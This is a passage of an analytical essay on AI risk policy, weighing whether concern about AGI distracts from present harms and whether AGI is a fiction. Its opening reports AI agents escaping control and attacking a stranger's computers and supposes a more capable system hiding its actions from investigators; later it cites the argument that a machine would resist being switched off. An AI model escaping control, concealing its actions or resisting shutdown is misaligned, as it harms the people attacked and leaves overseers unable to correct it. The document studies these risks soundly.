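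The case for waiting assumes that people will recognize warning signs and respond to them. The events of 2026 support the first assumption much more than the second. After AI agents broke out and attacked a stranger's computers, few people disputed that this could happen, and nobody had to prove it in theory. But the companies alone decided how long to pause and when it was safe to resume, and any company that wanted to carry on was free to do so. The systems involved also left behind thousands of messages for investigators to read. A more capable system that was concealing its actions might leave none, so a year without warnings would not show that the danger had passed.

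A clearer warning also doesn't make it easier to stop. By the time AI comes close to human level, it will be earning its makers much more money, and more of the economy will depend on it. Public anger over lost jobs might give politicians a reason to act, but elections and legislation would still be slow. Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, a European Union law entered into force that postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. New York's law on the most advanced models takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's heads of government won't return to the subject until February, nearly three months after Christiano warned of a possible takeover within a year.

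## Whether concern about AGI distracts from present harms

In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for AI systems used in hiring, lending and policing. Six days later, it gained the power to enforce a separate set of rules on general-purpose AI models. The sequence resembles what critics of AGI planning have warned about since 2023, that concern about AGI takes attention, money or law-making away from present harms such as bias, fraud, surveillance and job loss. If this distraction objection is right, planning for AGI not only spends money but also leaves people to suffer harm that somebody would otherwise have prevented.

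The objection combines four claims that need different evidence:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms. Experiments and polls can test this.
- Donors and researchers move from present harms to AGI. Testing this takes records of grants and careers, and some idea of where the money and people would otherwise have gone.
- Legislators write laws for future systems instead of the ones in use. Bills are public, but it also matters why legislators passed, delayed or rejected them.
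- Company executives and a few technologists decide which risks count. Evidence for this would have to show who had access to decision-makers and what changed as a result.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a minister who has dinner with three chief executives may change her priorities even if voters' priorities stay the same.

### What the critics say

In June 2023, weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. According to the extract in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the editorial argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine sets countries racing to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating companies. It adds that the idea lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists"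 dominate the conversation. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes its closing lines, which call narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and "not constructive". Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) complains, fairly, that the editors dismissed AGI risk without engaging with the arguments for it.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, objected in March 2023 to the open letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter cited a paper she wrote with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the four replied that the harms of AI "are real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Rappler quotes them as saying that the companies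 are "rapidly centralizing power and increasing social inequities".

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not the Mitchell who co-wrote with Gebru) told El País in April 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". She also considers those threats very unlikely, so she sees no benefit in focusing on them.

Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, wanted governments to deal with current problems instead of what he called speculative and "sometimes somewhat futuristic" predictions. The editorial suggests that doomsday talk serves technology companies, but Clegg opposed such talk while speaking for one, so companies evidently disagree about which concerns are good for business.

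Swoboda and colleagues summarise a March 2024 blog post by David Thorstad, who has criticised the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Thorstad argued that companies use existential risk to look responsible while escaping pressure over the harm they already do, and that politicians can use it to hide their failure to deal with present problems. He also criticised people in the AI safety movement for repeatedly backing policies at the expense of addressing present harms.

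### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues turned these complaints into a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has the four effects listed in the table, and the second is that talk with those effects distracts people from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so they ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

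| Alleged effect | Is it happening? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown, since money can support work on both kinds of risk |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. Academics and campaigners also take part | Probably not. Executives had power and money already | It could, but companies in many industries do the same |
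| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence | Little evidence. OpenAI allegedly used staff agreements to keep safety concerns from regulators | Somewhat, if they also played down present harms |
| Politicians write laws for future AI | Mostly not, on the evidence up to 2024 | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

The paper also questions the second premise, because attention to one risk can draw attention to others. It accepts that some distraction is possible, for instance when a measure that reduces bias does nothing to prevent extinction, but concludes that the argument as a whole "lacks empirical support".

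This formal version is easier to refute than what the critics wrote, because its first premise requires all four effects to be real, while a critic needs only one to have a point. Some of the paper's evidence is also weak. It cites Google's withdrawal of an image generator that made historically inaccurate pictures as a sign that companies care about present harms, but embarrassment would explain the withdrawal just as well. The early history of DeepMind and OpenAI is also at least some evidence that warnings about AGI encouraged investment.

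Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and campaigns against superintelligence. His affiliation makes evidence from people with less at stake more valuable, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the paper, because readers can check its reasoning.

### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

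In each experiment, one group read five headlines with opening lines that presented AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

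If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings. The P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, and about three or four would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

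| What participants rated | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | 0.22 |
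| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Only one of the six results for immediate harm points towards distraction, a fall of 0.42 points in May that only just missed the threshold. The larger June experiment didn't repeat it, and its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect probably lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. But half the people in the May experiment were British and everyone in June was American, so British readers may respond differently. Each participant also rated only one statement about immediate harms in May, but all of them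 in June.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. Hoes announced the paper by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom", so she doesn't seem to have wanted to defend talk of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase but points out that any bias it reveals would have worked against her result.

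The experiments measured what ordinary people thought just after reading a few headlines. They can't show the effect of years of such headlines, or how legislators, donors and newspaper editors respond. People can also rate every risk as more worrying at once, but a front page has limited space, so a story about extinction displaces another story. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

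Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, examined whether the burst of publicity about AI extinction risk in spring 2023 distracted from present harms. Google searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias rose afterwards, and researchers who work on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. He also estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches on other subjects, and most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The largest fall was in searches for copyright, which dropped by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, but searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by the same amount. Grunewald called each piece of evidence weak and said that his own work was closer to existential risk than to present harms. His data cover less than a year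 after the publicity began, so they don't show what happened later.

Talk of extinction may not interest people enough to distract them from present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Mental health, inequality and weapons of mass destruction did worse, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

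Three messages are a small sample for a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average, and a badly written appeal about extinction could have pulled down the extinction average. But Trippenbach and colleagues also report search data that fit the ranking. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the press reported suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025.

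The researchers, from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, are worried about extinction. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because public pressure on these issues could also lead to rules against catastrophic risks. Someone who works on present harms might reasonably object to being used for that purpose, but such a campaign would draw more public attention to those harms.

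### Money and talent

Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how companies and governments use automated systems, argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that work on long-term risk receives outsized resources. Their main figure, from a 2023 overview, is the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research over several years. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited applications for about $40 million more in funding for technical safety research. That July the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund with partners from other governments, companies and charities.

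Money for work on AI's present effects has grown too. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as democracy, jobs and education. Two years earlier, a similar group had promised more than $200 million without saying when it would spend it. Grunewald's figures show the same trend for one organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League. The Ford Foundation gave it $570,000 in 2021 to cover five years. In August 2023, after the publicity about extinction, Ford gave it $1.33 million to cover three years, about four times as much per year.

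Growth in work on both AGI and present harms doesn't rule out diversion, because work on present harms might have grown faster if nobody had worried about AGI. That depends on what donors would have funded instead. Open Philanthropy's other large causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so money it didn't spend on AGI would probably go to malaria nets before audits of hiring software. If concern about AGI diverts this money, it does so mostly from the poor and the sick, and the right test of whether that is justified is a comparison with the best health charities.

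Researchers are more likely than donors to face a direct choice between the two subjects. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the AI safety field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people work in it full time. Some of them would otherwise be making AI more capable, but others have skills that a team studying bias or manipulation could use. Müller and Spielkamp give the example of chatbots that manipulate users' emotions, a problem that alignment researchers may neglect if most of their funding is for existential risk.

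The clearest case of diverted expertise is in the British government. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so it could concentrate on the most serious risks. One of the best-staffed public bodies in the field thus set aside bias, a present harm. But the government cited national security and crime as reasons for the change, and the institute set up a team to study the use of AI for fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms.

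### Law-making

Most of the evidence in Swoboda and colleagues' paper dates from 2024 or earlier. It includes President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job loss. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Since 2024, critics have gained at least one good example, the European delay.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for particular uses of AI and for general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk uses address many of the harms the critics describe, such as biased hiring software. They were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law of July 2026 postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by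 a year. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August. Those rules require developers of the most powerful models to assess dangers that include losing control of the models.

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, many countries had not set up enforcement authorities, and the burden on companies would be too heavy. Digital rights campaigners blamed industry lobbying. The Commission did not mention extinction, and neither explanation involves AGI. The same amending law also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from December 2026, so legislators hadn't lost interest in present harms.

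Competition for staff may still have played some part. The European standards bodies that write the technical standards don't supervise general-purpose models, but the Commission's AI Office does, and the Commission was late with guidance on which uses count as high-risk. If its officials gave priority to general-purpose models, they had less time for work on present harms. However, the rules for those models also address present concerns by requiring developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

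California and New York have passed laws on both present harms and catastrophic risks from AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the vetoed bill overlooked smaller models that might prove just as dangerous and could hold back innovation. Concern about other risks thus helped to defeat a bill about catastrophe, the reverse of what the distraction objection predicts. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Two weeks later he signed one that requires companies offering chatbot companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's rule for AI companions has applied since November 2025.

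Laws on present harms have met opposition mainly because of their cost to business. In August 2025 Colorado postponed its law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, after companies and the governor complained that complying would be hard. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome, and criticised Colorado's by name. His order also threatened laws on catastrophic risk. People who want rules for today's AI and people who want rules for AGI therefore often have the same opponents, and fighting each other hurts both groups.

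### Who sets the agenda

Critics also object to who gets to speak. The *Nature* editorial quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who says that letters by industry leaders are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by academic ethicists who accuse the same leaders of monopolising the debate. The editorial asked governments to invite researchers who study AI's harms, and people from communities AI has harmed, to meetings such as the British summit of November 2023. The request is reasonable, though Marginal Revolution mocked it, and governments can grant it without giving up any planning for AGI.

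Three of the summit's four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with misinformation, bias and job losses. That is a fair reason for one summit to focus on existential risk, since a danger to the whole world needs an international response, but only if governments also act on the other problems at home.

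Müller and Spielkamp describe a more specific route to influence. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The example shows that people worried about AGI had access to policymakers, but not that they displaced other concerns. The Senate held nine forums on AI in late 2023, and only one was mainly about alignment and doomsday scenarios. The others dealt with subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

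Müller and Spielkamp also argue that work on present harms and work on AGI can't coexist fairly while people compare them by expected value. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by the number of people in all future generations, no injustice to people alive today can outweigh the result. They add that extinction looks neutral because everybody opposes it, whereas politicians dealing with discrimination or jobs have to choose whose interests come first.

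That is a strong criticism of anyone who counts trillions of future people, and Thorstad's calculations are another reason not to count them. It has less force against the earlier case for planning, which counted only people alive today in its break-even probabilities. Müller and Spielkamp are less convincing when they claim that a focus on existential risk suits companies because it doesn't threaten their profits. A company can fund safety research cheaply, but OpenAI lost a product launch in 2026 because of worries about losing control of its model, and a halt to training would cost the industry far more.

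Experts who can name only a few concerns don't divide neatly into one camp worried about present harms and another worried about future ones. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of experts picked the three kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities in AI systems tied at 21.6%. The list mixes present harms with future ones, and several are both. The question covered only five years, so it would have understated concern about later risks.

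### Tegmark's reply and the limits on resources

Max Tegmark lists distraction from present harms among the excuses for ignoring the risk of superintelligence. In Time, he names more than a dozen other problems with AI, including bias, surveillance and job losses, and supports more work on all of them. But he thinks that refusing to discuss superintelligence because it distracts from these problems is like refusing to discuss an approaching asteroid because it distracts from climate change. If superintelligence kills everyone in the coming decades, he writes, "all other risks will stop mattering".

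The comparison shows that one serious problem isn't a reason to ignore another, but not that there is enough time and money for both. Responding to a real asteroid would take a great deal from climate policy, and people would accept that because they could calculate that the asteroid was coming. Tegmark's reply therefore persuades only people who already think the danger from AGI is large, and Melanie Mitchell doesn't. The two kinds of AI risk also compete more than asteroids and climate change do. An astronomer is of little use to a climate ministry, but the same regulator, computer scientists and parliamentary committee may have to deal with both biased software and AGI.

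A critical essay in Undark argues that society cannot attend to everything because money and attention are finite in practice, and that the signatories of the 2023 statement conceded this by calling extinction a "priority". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) adds that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It argues that the company heads who signed the statement should have shut down their data centres at once if they thought that existing systems or their successors might kill everyone. The argument makes a fair point about consistency, but it treats a problem as urgent only when the damage is close, which ignores Russell's point about preparation time.

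People can agree that resources are limited and still want to spend some on both problems. Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors, who take the most serious cases first, so that each extra inspector achieves less than the one before. Let the value of n inspectors be √n for work on AGI and 3√n for work on present harms. If all ten work on present harms, the total value is 3 × √10, or about 9.5. If one moves to AGI, the total is 3 × √9 + √1 = 10. Even a regulator who thinks present harms matter three times as much should therefore move one inspector. In this example, the move does distract from present harms, as the critics say, because the value of that work falls from about 9.5 to 9, but it is still worthwhile, as Tegmark says.

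The result depends on the weights, and the two sides disagree about them. Someone who gives work on AGI no weight should leave all ten inspectors where they are. For a similar reason, Grunewald came to think that arguing about distraction was a mistake, since people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to argue about.

Price, a philosopher who helped to run two Cambridge centres on existential risk and AI, thinks the burden of proof lies with the sceptics. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that the risk of a serious accident on a commercial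 flight, about 1 in 10 million, would be a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone.

This is a sensible limit on the danger a company may impose on others. It is much less useful for deciding how to divide a budget, because many imaginable disasters are likelier than 1 in 10 million. On the earlier figures, a $10 billion research programme against a risk that small would cost over 100 times what it was worth. Price is persuasive on the narrower point that *Nature*'s editors didn't have the evidence to dismiss the risk so confidently.

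### Measures that serve both concerns

Some measures would help against both present harms and AGI. The pause letter recommended marking AI-generated media so that people can tell it from real media, which Gebru and her co-authors had also proposed in 2021. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they said they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but thought fearmongering overshadowed them. Independent audits, compulsory reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers also help with both. An auditor who can examine a model for bias already has much of the access needed to test it for dangerous abilities.

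Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. One reason is that institutions learn by doing, so a regulator that has never made a company withdraw a biased model is unlikely to stop a dangerous one. Early decisions also restrict later ones, as Price points out, so a government that lets companies regulate themselves today may find it hard to take control back. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues for a more direct connection, in which existing kinds of AI could make known existential risks worse without anyone building AGI. If disinformation makes it harder for governments to cooperate, for instance, they will respond less well to a pandemic or a nuclear crisis.

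Some people go further and conclude that nobody needs to study AGI separately. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed and bad regulation, which people already have good reason to correct, and correcting them would deal with the existential risk too. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. For example, several research groups could each act responsibly and still produce results that are dangerous when combined. People may also be unable to correct their failings well enough, and they might not get a second chance with a superintelligence.

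The two concerns also conflict in places. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets outside researchers look for bias and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. But nobody can recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. Licensing only a handful of companies to build the most powerful systems would make those systems easier to supervise but increase the concentration of power that Gebru and her co-authors complained about. Safety work can also cause present harm. To build a filter against abusive text, OpenAI used a contractor that paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse.

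Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend assessing particular risks separately from the politics of risk, and warn that society may otherwise manage neither short-term nor long-term risks. This would help in deciding, for example, whether to publish a model's weights, because people who want openness and people who fear misuse could at least agree on what tests of the model had found. They would still have to decide how much danger to accept in return for less concentrated power, which tests can't settle.

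## The view that AGI is a fiction

Moving an inspector from work on biased software to work on AGI would be a waste if AGI could never exist. Critics who call AGI a fiction mean at least four different things by that.

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that training a machine to human level would take an impossible amount of computing. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, thinks the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat AGI as part of a sales pitch. Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expect human-level machines one day, but not from larger language models. People often quote them in support of the claim that AGI is a fiction, although neither believes it.

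If van Rooij is right, planners have no coming AGI to prepare for. If Kelly is right, they have to describe the danger in different terms. Bender and Hanna give people a reason to distrust what companies say about AGI. If LeCun and Marcus are right, people have more time than the fast forecasts suggest, but some of today's safety research is about the wrong kind of machine.

### Attempts to prove that AGI is impossible

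In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have formally proved that creating human-level cognition is intractable. A problem is intractable if the computing it needs grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve the larger cases. They concluded that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy". Van Rooij's claim is about what engineers can do in practice. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, she responds to people who say AGI is possible in principle by saying that this doesn't make it doable.

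The proof gives an imaginary engineer better conditions than any real one has. She can freely draw examples of situations paired with what people did in them. She only has to find a program, below a certain length, that picks an acceptable behaviour more often than random guessing would. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of acceptable ones in situation s, the program A must satisfy

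probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε,

where ε is the margin over guessing. If 4 behaviours out of 100 are acceptable, guessing succeeds 4% of the time and the program has to do somewhat better. That is much less than anyone would demand of AGI, so a proof that even this is intractable would be a very strong result.

Van Rooij and colleagues compare the engineer's task with a puzzle about strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that this puzzle is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. If the engineer had a machine that could learn human behaviour from examples, she could feed it the labelled strings and check whether the program it produced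 did better than a coin toss. That would solve a puzzle that computer scientists believe no fast method can solve, so Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such machine can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. The engineer needs a machine that learns human behaviour, but the proof concerns a machine that must learn strings with any pattern at all. Human behaviour is highly structured; chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess. A machine could use that structure to learn human behaviour and still fail on the strings in the proof.

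Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The same steps would then prove that computers can't learn to sort the photographs, which they have done well since 2012, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The proof actually shows that no machine can efficiently learn every possible pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

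A defender of the proof could reply that people can carry out any procedure, including encryption, so their behaviour contains patterns that no machine can learn. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited memory and do such work on paper. If the training examples include those written steps, the pattern may become much easier to learn. He also notes that learning methods have built-in tendencies that suit some kinds of data, as the networks that first did well on ImageNet suited natural images. He doesn't claim that AGI is feasible, because nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable either.

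Guerzhoy says somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely before the proof could be repaired. This puts sceptics who think AGI is too vague to define at odds with those who rely on the proof, because nobody can prove a theorem about something that can't be defined.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further than van Rooij and call AGI "mathematically impossible". They think the mind is purely physical, but argue that a computer can only run mathematical models. Mathematics, they say, can only partly model people and their surroundings, because both are complex systems that keep changing in ways no fixed set of equations captures.

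They express this through ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one long history has the same averages as many histories side by side. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, money grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she started with, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is more than $13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents, so the average is a very poor guide to what happens to most players.

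Machine learning theory guarantees good results only when new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life constantly produces cases that don't, so no amount of training can prepare a machine for them.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that the machine will fail. Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains deal with new situations without preparation, so some physical systems can do it. One reply is that a powerful enough computer could simulate a brain, since a brain is a physical system. They answer that the engineer would need to know the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but engineers may not need to copy one, just as they built aircraft without a complete model of a bird. Evolution also produced brains without a model, although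 it had billions of years and a whole planet.

Max Tegmark answers a cruder version of the impossibility claim. In *Time*, he says people often tell him that human-level intelligence is something mysterious that can exist only in brains. He calls this "carbon chauvinism" because he thinks intelligence is information processing, whether carbon or silicon does it. He challenges people who disagree to say publicly which tasks AI will never do. His reply doesn't answer van Rooij or Landgrebe and Smith, who don't rely on anything special about carbon, but his challenge is a fair one to put to them too.

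A 2016 report by AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, said that a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell objects that the report gave no argument or evidence for this, and asks what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He compares the claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspects the AI researchers behind it were uniting to defend their field against what they saw as an attack. He is right that the claim had no support, but he reads a lot into one sentence about robots in films. His question about atoms also doesn't affect van Rooij's argument, because van Rooij accepts that such an arrangement might exist and denies that anyone could find it.

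### Objections to the concept

In his 2017 essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so minds and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. A calculator, for example, beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

Russell points out that a machine could exceed people on every dimension that matters, but argues that it wouldn't have to in order to gain power over them. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people aren't smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. People could end up in the same position if machines surpassed them in the abilities that confer power, even if the machines were worse at other things.

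Russell's reply doesn't refute another of Kelly's arguments, that thinking alone doesn't produce progress because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. This is a reason to doubt that AI would transform the world within weeks, but it doesn't make the idea of a superhuman machine meaningless.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make the more limited claim that AGI is a bad goal for a research field, not that it is impossible. Part of their reason is that people who use the word seem to agree when they don't. They list eight things that "general" can mean, including handling many tasks, being trainable for any task, and coping with data the system hasn't seen. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do, but according to press reports the paper cites, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed privately that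 AGI would mean systems able to earn $100 billion in profits.

Vague goals also lead to bad science. If researchers don't say beforehand what result would count against their claim, they can present almost any result as a step towards AGI. Definitions of AGI also contain hidden value judgements, because someone has to decide which abilities matter. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, found that existing definitions rest on incompatible values.

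Other writers use the same vagueness to argue that AGI is not a real danger. In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller argues that predictions of AI disaster rest on three connected mistakes: believing that a machine can have general intelligence at all, attributing human goals and desires to machines, and assuming that superior intelligence brings unlimited power. Russell's off-switch argument counters the objection about human desires, since a machine with any objective would have a reason to keep running. The objection about unlimited power is stronger, because building a factory or an army takes more than intelligence.

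Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of one grand one. They would spread computing power across different approaches and let users, people affected by AI, data labelers and experts from other fields help choose the goals. If the field must have a single aim, they suggest benefiting people. They admit that they can't rule out an account of AGI that avoids the problems they describe.

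The objection doesn't show that governments can ignore the danger. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves mention privacy and fairness as useful ideas with disputed meanings, and governments still pass privacy laws. But the objection does expose a weakness in some plans. If a law took effect only when a company built AGI, the company could avoid it by choosing a definition that its product didn't meet.

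### The charge that AGI is a sales pitch

Bender and Hanna argue that companies use the label "AI" to make ordinary automation look like a mind. In their view, people who promise that AI will save the world and people who warn that it will end the world both help to sell it by making it sound immensely powerful.

Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, who writes that "the loudest prophets of superintelligence are those building the very systems they warn against". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that AGI has become the expected next step after language models "with little proof, beyond speculation". Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, calls AGI a convenient fiction in a feature summarised in NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*.

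In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute the belief to ideology as well as money. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These overlapping movements mostly hope that technology will let people escape human limits or secure a vast future. Gebru and Torres trace the wish to build AGI to these movements, and the movements to 20th-century eugenics.

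Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory because nobody can disprove it. The definition is flexible, and when a predicted date passes, believers set a new one. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, notes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, and blames them on vague theory and the temptation to profit from the excitement. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims without enough support.

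The charge is partly true. AI companies raise money on the promise of AGI, and they sometimes claim too much. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

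Commercial motives don't fully explain the concern about AGI. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI product to sell when they raised it. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety tests, a decision that is hard to explain as marketing. A company's motives also don't determine whether its claim is true. Someone who sells smoke detectors has a reason to exaggerate the risk of fire, but the risk is still real.

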